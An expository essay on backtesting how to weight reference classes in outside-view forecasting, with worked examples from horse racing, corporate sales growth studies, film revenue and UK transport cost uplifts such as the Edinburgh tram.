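# Backtesting reference-class weights on resolved historical questions

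## What a weighting scheme is and how it is tested on the past

To judge how likely an event is, forecasters often gather similar past cases and count how often the event occurred among them. These cases form a *reference class*, and the frequency of the event within it is the *base rate*. (When the forecast concerns a quantity, such as a cost or a growth rate, the base rate is the whole distribution of outcomes in the class.) A forecast based on this record is an *outside view*, while an *inside view* is based on the details of the case itself. Most cases belong to several reference classes whose base rates usually differ, so the forecaster needs a *weighting scheme*, a rule for how much each class, or each past case, should count.

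People usually set the weights by intuition. A *backtest* instead applies each scheme to past cases as if the outcomes were still unknown, then scores the forecasts against what happened. Researchers have run backtests, or similar tests, on subjects ranging from company sales to armed conflict. Anyone who uses the record of earlier technologies to forecast how artificial intelligence will develop must also choose weights.

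### Several classes that fit one case

In 2008 a racehorse named Big Brown won the Kentucky Derby and the Preakness Stakes, and needed only the Belmont Stakes to complete the American Triple Crown. *The Outside View* (Mauboussin, 2009) uses the horse to introduce the difference between the inside view and the outside view. On the inside view, his prospects looked excellent. He had never lost, he had won the first two races by about five lengths each, and the betting odds implied a chance of more than 75% in the third.

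The record of earlier horses was much less encouraging, though how much less depends on which horses one counts. Of the 29 that had stood one win from the Triple Crown, 11 had succeeded, or 38%. Since 1950 only 3 of 20 had done so, or 15%. None of the six most recent contenders had. Each class gives a base rate for horses in this position, and each contains horses much like Big Brown. He finished last despite the bettors' confidence, but that single result is little help in choosing between 38%, 15% and zero. Mauboussin suggests better breeding and larger fields as reasons for the drop after 1950, but whoever chose that year as the cutoff had presumably already seen the results.

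In *Only the Bad Die Young*, Luo and Stark (2014) followed 81,000 full-service restaurants and some 1.8 million other service businesses in the western United States over twenty years. Suppose someone opens a restaurant with four employees and wants to know whether it will last four years. The median lifespan of all new full-service restaurants was 4.5 years, so the answer is probably yes. Among restaurants that opened with five or fewer employees, the median was 3.75 years, so the answer is probably no. Among other service businesses of every size, it was 4.25 years, so the answer is probably yes again. The answers differ because they depend on which businesses one counts as similar to the new restaurant. More data would not have settled the question, since with counts this large, chance has almost nothing to do with the disagreement.

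Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives the usual advice that a class should be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the case. These two demands conflict. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, take the second to its extreme with the example of forecasting a war in the Middle East, where a forecaster who insists on matching every relevant feature of the present situation is left with no past cases. The forecaster has to stop adding features before that point, but the data do not determine where. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* concludes that choosing a class already requires an idea of similarity, so the choice reintroduces the subjective judgement that the outside view was supposed to keep out.

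### Four ways to set the weights

Write $b_k$ for the base rate in class $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight on that class, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. The forecast is the weighted average

$$p = \sum_k w_k b_k.$$

One weighting scheme gives a single class a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The best-known rule for choosing that class is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's, which is to use the narrowest class that has adequate statistics (restated in Loui 2013, *Computing Reference Classes*). The main difficulty is deciding what counts as adequate. Twenty races might be enough and six probably are not, but Reichenbach's rule does not include a threshold.

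**Equal weighting** counts every class the same. For Big Brown, the average of 38%, 15% and 0% is 18%. This is less neutral than it looks because the three classes are nested. The six latest contenders appear in all three, while the nine horses from before 1950 appear only in the largest. Each of the latest six therefore counts about seven times as much in the average as each of the early nine. A forecaster who adds another narrow class changes those ratios without meaning to.

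**Similarity weights.** Here the weights grow with how closely a past case resembles the present one. Gilboa and colleagues define the probability of an event as

$$p = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event occurred in past case $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $s_i$ measures the similarity of that case to the new one. If every $s_i$ is the same, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If $s_i$ is 1 inside some class and 0 outside it, the formula gives the one-class rule. The open question is where $s$ comes from, and Gilboa and colleagues propose to fit it, by looking for the similarity function that best accounts for the outcomes already on record.

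The forecaster fits **estimated weights** to the size of each class's past forecast errors, so that classes with a better record count more. Fitting a similarity function to data is a closely related method. Estimated weights often do worse than simpler ones, because fitting them to a short record adds new errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on averaging forecasts, reports that equal weights often do better than more complicated schemes.

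In practice the weights are mostly guesses, though sometimes careful ones. The course notes *combining forecasts* estimate the chance that the autobiography *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a given week. Four overlapping classes of earlier bestsellers gave base rates of 33%, 20%, 25% and 50%, from 15, 5, 4 and 2 cases. Weighting them by rough quality scores gave an average of 30%. A more formal version first corrected the largest class for an expected bias, since *Will* had been number one the week before and that class included weaker books. It then weighted each class by the inverse of its variance, which had one component for dissimilarity and another for the small number of cases. This gave 34%. The class with two cases got only about a twentieth of the weight, although it was the most similar of the four. Reducing the weight of one class that largely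 repeated another raised the estimate to 36%. A colleague who noticed that autobiographies tend to stay on the list gave a forecast well above 50% and turned out to be right.

The notes sensibly conclude that new information about the case can be more useful than further work on the weights. But they contain no evidence that 36% was a better forecast than 30%, and one book could not have provided any.

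### Why one outcome cannot decide

A simpler example, which later sections reuse, illustrates the difficulty with numbers. Three reference classes fit a question, with base rates of 10%, 30% and 60%. Equal weights give a forecast of 33%. A forecaster who thinks the first class is by far the closest match might choose weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a forecast of 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06, or 21%.

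The usual score for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Scheme | Forecast | Brier score if the event does not happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class only | 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Second class only | 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
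| Third class only | 60% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 33% | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 21% | 0.044 | 0.624 |

The unequal weights beat the equal ones by 0.067 if the event does not happen and lose by 0.180 if it does, so which weights score better on this question depends only on the outcome. Neither average has the best score in either column. On a single question, the best score always goes to the class with the highest or lowest rate, so averages can only prove useful over many questions.

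Suppose a long run of questions has these same three base rates, and the event happens in a share $q$ of them. The average Brier score of a constant forecast $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term is the same for every scheme, so the scheme whose forecast is nearer to $q$ scores better. The forecast of 21% therefore beats the forecast of 33% when $q$ is below about 27%, the midpoint between them. If $q$ is exactly 21%, the unequal weights gain only 0.015 per question on average, while the gain or loss on any one question is several times larger.

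### The steps of a backtest

A backtest uses *resolved questions*, which are forecasting questions whose answers are now known.

1. Fix a *forecast date*, the past date at which the forecaster is imagined to stand. Only information from before that date may enter the forecast.
2. List the cases that had finished by then, sort them into reference classes and compute the base rates.
3. Set the weights. Equal weights need no further data, but estimated weights need fitting, and only on forecasts whose errors were already visible at the forecast date.
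4. Compute each scheme's forecast for the same questions and score it against what happened.
5. Move the date forward, let the newly finished cases into the record, and repeat. Then compare the average scores.

The second step, using only outcomes known by the forecast date, is easy to get wrong. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) forecast growth over the $h$ years after year $t$. They use a past observation from year $s$ only if $s + h \leq t$. A five-year forecast made at the end of 2000 can therefore use only growth periods that began in 1995 or earlier. With a ten-year window of candidates, the starting years run from 1986 to 1995.

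The same condition applies to yes-or-no questions, where breaking it does quieter damage. Take the restaurant again, and a forecast date at the start of 2000. Only restaurants that had opened by the start of 1996 have had four years in which to survive or fail. It is tempting to add those that opened in 1998 and had already closed, since their fate is no longer in doubt. But the survivors from 1998 are still waiting for a verdict, so this adds failures without the matching successes and the survival rate comes out too low. (Statistical methods exist that use unfinished cases properly, by counting each business as at risk only for as long as its record runs. Luo and Stark use one.)

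*Leakage* is information from after the forecast date that reaches the forecast or the design of the test. It can enter through the data or through the person who picks the classes and already knows how things turned out. A related mistake is to try many schemes and report the one with the best score, since that score will be partly luck. The standard protection is a *hold-out set*, a group of resolved cases that the researcher sets aside while choosing a rule and uses only to score the chosen rule. A long list of questions can also carry less information than its length suggests, because ten questions about the same recession can all depend on one event. Statisticians therefore use the *effective number of questions*, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

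### Calibration and sharpness

The Brier score mixes two qualities that some studies report separately. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. *Sharpness* is how far the forecasts depart from the overall average, and so how much they distinguish between cases.

If 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster sorts the questions into two halves and gives 10% to one and 50% to the other; 5 events occur in the first half and 25 in the second. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but sharper, and scores 0.17. A third forecaster who gave the same halves 0% and 90% would be sharper still but poorly calibrated, and would score about 0.26, worse than the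 first forecaster.

This matters for weights because averaging across classes tends to pull forecasts toward the middle. A scheme that weights broad classes heavily may give nearly the same answer to every question and still look excellent on a calibration chart. Tests on whole distributions have the same limitation. Theising and colleagues find the percentile at which each company's actual growth falls in the forecast distribution, then check whether those percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. An even spread suggests calibration. But a forecaster who gave every company the pooled distribution of all companies would also get an even spread, provided growth rates behaved the same way over time, without distinguishing any company from another.

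### Three questions that studies run together

Suppose that, on the earlier question with base rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, an expert who has studied the case closely says 70%, and the event does not happen. The expert's Brier score is 0.49, far worse than that of either weighted average. Similar results over many such questions would be good evidence for the outside view, but no evidence about whether the weights that gave 33% were better than those that gave 21%.

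The best-known stories in this field are about whether the outside view beats the inside view. Flyvbjerg retells one from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A member with long experience then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The story involves only one reference class, so nobody had to weight anything. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested a similar question on private-equity investments and found that a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

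A different question is which class works best, which in the example means whether the forecaster should have used 10%, 30% or 60%. The company study by Theising and colleagues addresses this question by building classes from one characteristic at a time, such as past operating margin or total assets, and ranking the characteristics. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) extends the search to classes built on several characteristics together. A good result in this kind of test identifies a good class, but doesn't show whether an average over several classes would have done even better.

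Testing the weights requires holding the classes fixed and changing only the $w_k$. Such tests are much rarer, and other comparisons are easily mistaken for them. If a similarity-weighted forecast beats the experts, the gain may come from using past cases at all, and an equal-weighted average of the same cases might have done just as well. Lovallo and colleagues also ran a second test, on film revenues, comparing a method they call similarity-based forecasting with existing methods. How much we can learn about weights from such a comparison depends on whether one of the existing methods used the same films with equal weights.

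Much of the published evidence answers the first two questions, partly because the third is statistically harder. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) analyses tests that compare two differently weighted averages of the same forecasts. Both averages contain the errors of those forecasts, and the variability from those errors can easily obscure even large differences due to the weights.

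## Choosing and weighting similar cases in business forecasts

Companies publish comparable figures every year, so business forecasters have far more past cases to draw on than forecasters of wars or inventions. Theising and colleagues took advantage of this to run a very large backtest of reference classes for sales growth. They compared hundreds of ways to build a class, but always weighted the cases within it equally. Two studies of film revenue come closer to testing how much each case should count.

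### Picking neighbours on one variable

The data cover 21,808 US companies outside finance and real estate from 1950 to 2019, with about 304,000 yearly observations. For each forecast, Theising and colleagues first gather candidates from a window of past years. A candidate is one company in one past year $s$ whose $h$-year growth period has ended by the forecast date ($s + h \leq t$), as the earlier rule requires. They sort the candidates by a single variable and find where the company they are forecasting would fall in that order. Its reference class is a fixed fraction of the candidates, half from just above that position and half from just below. For a company at either end of the order, the class is the slice at that end. The growth rates of the selected candidates form the forecast distribution.

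Suppose 1,000 candidates are sorted by operating margin (earnings before interest and taxes as a share of sales), and the company being forecast would rank 400th. With a class size of 5%, its reference class is the 50 nearest candidates in the ranking, 25 on each side. If 10 of those 50 grew by more than 20%, the forecast chance of such growth is 20%.

Every company gets its own class. An older scheme by Mauboussin and Callahan instead sorts companies into ten equal groups by sales, with an eleventh for the largest 1%. A company near the edge of a group may have more in common with companies in the next group than with most of those in its own.

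The evidence is old because forecasters can only use growth periods that have finished. With a 30-year window, a ten-year forecast made in 2018 uses data going back to 1979. The forecaster has to assume that whatever linked margins to growth in the 1980s still does.

Theising and colleagues tested 324 combinations of 27 variables, three class sizes (1%, 2.5% and 5%) and four windows (5, 10, 20 and 30 years). They also tested four versions of the older scheme and eight versions of classes based on industry, for a total of 336. They ran all of them for horizons of one, three, five and ten years, and made no forecast where a class had fewer than 20 members.

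### Which classes matched the outcomes

Theising and colleagues rank the combinations by how evenly the outcomes spread across the forecast percentiles. They check this at nine percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, with extra attention to the extremes. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of companies should land below the 10th percentile of their own forecast distribution. If the lowest tenth instead reaches up to the 11th percentile, the miss there is one percentage point. They add up the nine misses to score each combination. The table shows the average miss in percentage points (the sum divided by nine) for the best version of each kind of class.

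| Reference class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past change in operating margin | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Similar operating margin | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Similar sales (Mauboussin and Callahan) | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Same broad industry | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Same narrow industry | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 3.18 |

Classes based on past changes in operating margin did best at every horizon, though the best period over which to measure the change varied between six and ten years. Industry classes did worst of the kinds in the table at one, three and five years. Yet analysts who value a company often start from others in its industry.

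Theising and colleagues suggest that margins condense a lot of information about a company's competitive position. For one-year forecasts from 2018, they built classes for imaginary companies with falling, steady and rising margins. Median growth rose from about 0% for a company near the bottom of the range to 4.7% for one near the top. The standard deviation of growth rates changed more, from about 27 percentage points near the bottom to 12 in the middle and 29 near the top. Much of what this variable measures may therefore be how erratic a company is, and erratic companies need wider forecasts in both directions.

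Class size made little difference. One-year forecasts from classes built on the six-year margin change missed by 0.17 points when the class held 2.5% of the candidates and by 0.18 when it held 1%. But in a later example with a 30-year window, even about 1% of the candidates came to more than a thousand past cases. These results are therefore little help in deciding whether a forecaster with 20 cases should add another 20 that fit less well. The question matters in company valuation, where Knudsen and co-authors used a similarity measure to form peer groups of just six companies. Theising and colleagues think such a small group raises the risk of bias, but they did not test groups of that size.

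### Choosing the winner on the same data

Each forecast in this backtest used only earlier data, but Theising and colleagues ranked the 336 combinations on the full set of forecasts and reported the best scores from that same set. They don't describe a hold-out set. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known that a six-year margin change with a 30-year window would score best.

Luck in choosing among 336 combinations is unlikely to explain the broad ranking, because margin changes of several lengths took the top places at all four horizons, well ahead of the industry classes. The exact winner is less certain. The best two variables for one-year forecasts, the six-year and seven-year margin changes, differ by only 0.0002 in the summed score, which is too little to favor either. Theising and colleagues leave open whether the differences between variables are statistically significant.

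Each combination has between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests because companies in the same decade share the same booms and recessions. Ten-year forecasts with a 30-year window need enough finished cases before them and ten years of data after them, so they can start only between 1989 and 2009 and cover just three non-overlapping decades. Window length also changes the years on which a combination is scored. One-year forecasts can start in 1955 with a five-year window, but only in 1980 with a 30-year window. Long windows could therefore appear better partly because they are scored on easier years.

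*Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* has a cleaner design. It matches each company to earlier cases with similar earnings histories and takes the median of what those cases went on to earn. As in the sales study, a match must lie at least $h$ years before the forecast. The researchers chose the number of neighbours and the length of the history, from one to five years, that gave the smallest average absolute error. They used only the years from 1979 to 1995 for this choice, so the later years could serve as a hold-out set.

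Unlike the percentile check, absolute error also rewards a forecaster who can tell strong companies from weak ones. The median still counts all neighbours equally, so this method also chooses cases without testing unequal weights.

### Several variables at once

In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) reran the sales backtest on the same data with classes built from several variables, which he combined in three ways. The first keeps only the cases that are close to the company on every variable. The second adds up the differences in rank across the variables and keeps the cases with the smallest totals. The third, the union, builds a separate class for each variable and pools them, so a case needs to be close on only one variable to be included.

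When he combined all the current figures, such as sales, assets and stock market ratios, with past growth and margin changes, the misses were 1.7 to 3.7 times as large as with the best single variable. He got the best results by first compressing the variables with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few summary ones. He then built classes on two or three of these summaries and pooled them. Compared with the best single variable, this cut the miss by 71% at one year, 50% at three, 44% at five and 38% at ten.

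These percentages make a small improvement look large. At one year, the average miss fell from 0.17 percentage points to 0.05, a difference too small for any executive to notice. The search was also about 200 times as large as the first, with 67,420 combinations per horizon, and the reported winners were again scored on the same forecasts used to select them.

A bigger problem appears when the winning class is applied to an actual company. Both studies use the manufacturer 3M as an example, starting in 2018. 3M had sales of about $33 billion, and 15 analysts expected them to change by between −2.4% and +3.3% over the next year. The table compares four reference classes for that forecast. The first column gives the average miss in the one-year backtest. The others give the class's chance of a fall of at least 25%, its chance of growth above 45%, and its standard deviation in percentage points,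 leaving out the most extreme 5% of cases.

| Reference class for 3M | Average miss | Fall of 25% or more | Growth above 45% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.50 | 8.7% | 11.6% | 32 |
| Similar sales | 0.57 | 4.6% | 1.5% | 11 |
| Similar six-year margin change | 0.17 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 13 |
| Several variables, pooled | 0.05 | 7.5% | 11.5% | 26 |

(In the first row, the miss is for a pool of all companies from the previous five years, while the other figures describe the whole data set.)

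Of the four classes, the one with by far the best score gives 3M an 11.5% chance of growing by more than 45% in a year. That is almost exactly the figure for all US companies, including tiny ones whose sales can double after one contract. The class of companies with similar sales has the worst score, but its forecast for 3M is much easier to believe.

Forecasts can be well calibrated across all companies without being good for any one of them. If they are too wide for large companies and too narrow for small ones, the large companies' outcomes bunch in the middle percentiles, the small companies' outcomes pile up at the extremes, and the combined percentiles can look even. Checking large and small companies separately would reveal the problem, as would a score that rewards sharpness. Theising says he mainly wanted calibrated forecasts and set sharpness aside. He adds that scores which reward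 both are suitable for comparing schemes only on the same set of forecasts, whereas in his study, which companies are available depends on the variables used because so many figures are missing.

The pool of all companies is another example. It involves no judgement of similarity, yet it beat both the industry classes and the sales groups at one, three and five years. This may be partly because industry is a poor guide to growth. But a check that ranks using every company above two sensible ways of selecting them is a weak basis for recommending any class.

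### Pooling classes as a form of equal weighting

In the 2024 backtest, the best classes at every horizon came from the union. This result bears on weights, although Theising does not present it that way. Suppose two classes have 500 members each and no members in common, and 10% of companies in the first and 30% in the second grew by more than 20%. The pooled class has 1,000 members, of whom 200 (50 plus 150) grew that fast. That is 20%, the equal-weights average of the two base rates.

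The classes in this backtest were equal in size and overlapped very little. For 3M, each of the three classes held a third of a percent of the candidates, and together they held 0.98%, close to the 1% they would have held with no overlap. Pooling them was therefore almost the same as averaging three reference classes with equal weights. Equal weighting did better than using only cases that matched in every respect.

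Theising reads this as support for taking the outside view over focusing on the particular case. A more mundane explanation is that pooling different classes usually widens the forecast, and the percentile check barely penalises a wide forecast. The 3M figures seem to fit this explanation well. A test with the Brier score, or a similar score for whole distributions, could distinguish between the two explanations. It could also compare equal and unequal weights on the same three classes. Both sales studies mention forecasts that weight each neighbour by its similarity, but only as a possible use or a subject for later work.

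### Companies that disappear

The sales backtest includes a company only if it is still in the data when the forecast period ends. 97.3% of companies remain after one year, 89.6% after three, 76.1% after five and 48.2% after ten. The rest may have gone bankrupt, merged or left the data for another reason.

The forecasts therefore describe companies that survive. For Amazon, the other example in both studies, the ten-year reference class in the 2024 backtest gives a 41.4% chance of sales growth above 5% a year. If companies like those in the class had survived at the average rate, and none of the missing ones had grown that fast, the share of all starting companies with such growth would be about 20%. The second assumption is too pessimistic, since some fast-growing companies disappear because larger ones buy them. The true figure is probably between about 20% and 41.4%, but the backtest doesn't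 provide enough information to estimate it more precisely. The percentile check doesn't reveal the distortion either, because both the reference class and the companies being scored exclude those that disappeared.

Missing history causes a different problem. Calculating a six-year margin change requires six years of earlier data, which about 43% of the observations lack. The remaining companies are older and perhaps easier to forecast, so the variable might have performed best only because it was tested on easier cases. Theising and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only observations for which this variable was available, and past margin changes still performed best. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come merely from leaving out young companies, though it doesn't address the problem of missing outcomes.

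### How far to move an expert toward the class

A business forecaster usually has an expert's estimate as well as a reference class, and must decide how much weight each deserves. Theising and colleagues describe a procedure from Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky, which moves the expert's figure toward the average of the class. If $e$ is the expert's forecast, $m$ the class average and $r$ the correlation between the expert's past forecasts and the outcomes, the corrected forecast is

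$$f = m + r(e - m).$$

An expert whose past forecasts had no relation to the outcomes gets no weight, and one with a perfect record keeps the original figure.

The most optimistic of 43 analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by 22.8% in the year after 2018. The reference class based on the six-year margin change has an average growth rate of 4.9%. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the corrected forecast is 13.9%. The later class, built from several variables, has an average of 12.0%, and the same correction gives 17.4%. Both classes scored very well on calibration, but their corrected forecasts differ by 3.5 percentage points. The analyst's forecast is also more unusual in the first class, where about 12% of companies grew faster than 22.8%, compared with about 20% in the second.

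Amazon's history suggests that the reference classes miss something. Theising compared its sales growth from 1995 onward with the forecasts that his best scheme would have given. After three spectacular early years, Amazon finished near the 75th percentile most of the time. He takes this as a sign that the method behaves sensibly. But if the forecasts use what is known about a company, its outcomes should vary across the forecast distribution. Repeated results near the 75th percentile are a reason to raise the forecast, and a correction based on the analysts might do that. Neither sales study tested the correction on past cases.

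### A few familiar investments or a wider class

The sales studies leave the choice of neighbours to a formula. Executives more often work from a few examples that they remember. This habit lost to a wider reference class in the private-equity test by Lovallo and colleagues. (Private-equity investors buy stakes in companies and try to judge the return in advance.)

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, an article from a series that Lovallo co-wrote, reports figures from such an exercise. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment from the bottom up, tracing the steps it would take to reach its targets. Their median expected return was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, including each category's relative quality and average return. Their forecast was more than double the median for the most similar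 investments, which puts that median below 25%.

The article presents this as a more accurate forecast but doesn't report what the investment went on to earn. The exercise shows that the group's expectations were far above the record, but it can't show which figure was closer to the actual return, even if most people would bet on the lower one.

People tend to remember successes and recent deals. A wider class may therefore improve on a few remembered cases because it includes more ordinary ones, and not simply because it is larger. Theising and colleagues object that people still chose the analogies in this research, so the same bias could still affect the selection. Either way, an investor can't infer from the result whether the closest investments in the wider class should count for more than the rest.

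### Similarity weights for film revenue

Lovallo and colleagues tested similarity-based forecasting on film revenue. This method combines a reference class with judgements of how closely each past case resembles the new one. It predicted revenue better than regression models, which estimate revenue from measured features of a film.

Lovallo described the study in a McKinsey podcast, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. He and Camerer formed a reference class of 40 films that shared genre, actors and story line. People saw a poster and a short description of a new film and rated its similarity to those 40. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual variables, such as budget and whether the film was an action film, the average error was 25%.

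He contrasted this with the head of a film studio, who put the studio's error at 100% and said it normally used one comparable film and never more than two. Lovallo offered to cut that error by three quarters, to 25%. But the studio head's example of a 100% error was a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million. Measured against the forecast, that error is 50%, so cutting it to 25% would only halve it. Lovallo also offered to forecast the studio's next set of films and be paid only if the forecasts helped. This would have been a better test than any on past films, since nobody could have known the outcomes. The studio head declined because he did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

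Similarity-based forecasting could beat an ordinary regression for at least two reasons other than its weights. It uses a hand-picked class of comparable films, and it uses people's impressions of the poster and description, which budget and genre do not capture. Testing the weights would require comparing the weighted forecasts with the plain average of the same 40 films.

Even that comparison needs care, because film revenues are so uneven. Suppose three past films made $40 million, $80 million and $300 million, and viewers' similarity ratings give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is $78 million (24 + 24 + 30), and the plain average is $140 million. If the new film makes $90 million, the weighted average is off by $12 million and the plain average by $50 million. But the median, $80 million, is off by only $10 million and uses no ratings. The weights helped here mainly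 by reducing the influence of one huge hit, so a fair test would also include the median, which the earnings study used.

Similarity ratings are less reliable for old films, because a viewer who knows that both films were hits may find them more alike than someone who has only seen the posters.

*Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) removes most of this risk by measuring similarity from the scripts. The researchers calculated the distance between scripts from three kinds of features, which covered genre and content, meaning, and the words used. Some features required human input, and others came from automated text analysis. A kernel method, which gives nearby cases more weight than distant ones, then forecasts revenue in time for the studio to decide whether to make the film. Its mean squared error was 29% lower than the benchmark methods', which corresponds to a typical error about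 16% smaller.

This result is encouraging for similarity weights, and the information comes early enough to be useful. But much of the improvement over methods that make less use of the scripts may come from the scripts rather than the weights. A test with the same scripts and distances, but equal weights for the nearest films, would show how much the similarity weights add.

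## Narrow and broad classes in construction projects

In the sales studies, even a narrow class could contain more than a thousand past cases. A forecaster estimating the cost of a tram line may have only a few dozen finished projects to draw on, and fewer with each feature they must share with the new one. Governments have nevertheless written reference classes into their budgeting rules, and the choice of class can change a budget by tens of millions of pounds.

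### From past overruns to an uplift

Planners call the procedure reference class forecasting. It starts from an ordinary cost estimate and corrects it for the errors in earlier estimates. For each finished project in the class, the forecaster works out the overrun, which is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, minus 1. The forecaster then chooses a probability $q$ of staying within budget and finds the overrun $u_q$ that a share $q$ of past projects did not exceed. This percentage is the *uplift*. With an estimate of $E$, the budget is

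$$B = E(1 + u_q).$$

Suppose five past tram lines had overruns of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and the estimate for a new one is £100 million. The median overrun is 20%, so a budget of £120 million has an even chance of being enough. Four of the five stayed within 40%, so £140 million has an 80% chance. If we add five road projects with overruns of −5%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the median of all ten is 15% and eight of them stayed within 30%, so the budgets for the same chances fall to £115 million and £130 million. The wider class has twice the data, but we can't tell from these ten numbers whether roads belong in it.

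In 2004 the UK Department for Transport adopted uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated in this way. The classes were broad. One covered metros, light rail, conventional rail and high-speed rail, and another covered everything from motorways to bicycle facilities. Flyvbjerg says statistical tests and other analyses supported treating the risk within each category as similar. The rail class of 46 projects gave an uplift of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. For roads, with 172 projects, the figures were 15% and 32%. Managers could use a lower uplift only if they had evidence that they estimated costs better than their colleagues had on the earlier projects.

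### The Edinburgh tram

The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first recorded use of these uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed the plans for Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance. It warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the point of final approval, which the tram had not reached.

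An encyclopedia article, *Reference class forecasting*, gives the tram's final cost as £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices, and its opening date as May 2014, three years late. On these figures, the tram cost almost twice the promoter's total and 57% more than the higher of Arup's two totals. This comparison is rough because the line that opened combined parts of the two lines planned in 2004.

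The promoter's figure was clearly too low, and Arup's correction went in the right direction. But the outcome is very weak evidence that rail was the right class, because the cost exceeded every forecast and so the highest uplift was bound to come closest. The 2004 guidance also had a range of 10% to 200% for IT systems. An uplift of 200% would have given £765 million, which is closer to the final cost than Arup's higher figure (£137 million off rather than £228 million), even though a tram is not an IT system.

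The outcome does not refute the rail class either. The class's uplift for a 90% chance of staying within budget was 68%, which brought the estimate for this project to £428 million. The tram cost far more than that, but one rail project in ten should exceed its 90% estimate even if the class is perfectly chosen.

### Where the UK department divides its classes

The department published new uplifts in 2020 in the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects produced them using a much larger set of projects, including those in Flyvbjerg's database. The table compares the old and new classes, along with classes made up only of UK projects.

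| Class | Projects | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 2004 | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Rail, 2020 | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Rail, 2020, UK only | 18 | 12% | 68% |
| Roads, 2004 | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Roads, 2020 | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Roads, 2020, UK only | 202 | 18% | 37% |
| Bridges and tunnels, 2004 | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Bridges and tunnels, 2020 | 117 | 20% | 62% |
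| Bridges and tunnels, 2020, UK only | 6 | 51% | 107% |

The median uplift for rail fell by half. For the Edinburgh tram, the new median would have given £303 million, less than the £320 million that Arup considered optimistic. The change shows how much an official figure can depend on which 46 projects happened to be in the sample. It does not test the 2004 uplifts on later projects, because the new rail data go back to 1964.

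The consultants then tested whether to split the classes further. They found no significant difference in overruns between bridges and tunnels, between world regions, or between cheap and expensive projects. Longer projects had larger overruns, about 13% for a three-year project and 30% for a ten-year one. That trend was not significant after they accounted for project type, so they did not split the classes by duration.

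These tests check whether a difference between two groups is too large to be due to chance, not whether the narrower class forecasts better. The six UK bridges and tunnels had a median overrun of 51%, against 20% for all 117 projects in the international class. The test gave a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the consultants recommended the international class. But with only six UK projects, the test could easily miss a large, real difference. For a bridge estimated at £100 million, the budget with an 80% chance of being enough is £162 million using the international class and £207 million using the UK one.

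The consultants consider a class of fewer than 20 projects too small and advise using international data instead. Their cutoff adds a missing threshold to Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. It also means that a twentieth project can take a UK class from no weight to full weight. UK buildings qualify with 25 projects, and their uplift for an 80% chance is 42%, half the 84% for the international class. A forecaster could instead use a weighted average of the two uplifts, giving the UK class more weight as its projects accumulate. Choosing between these rules would require a hold-out set, which the consultants' tests did not use.

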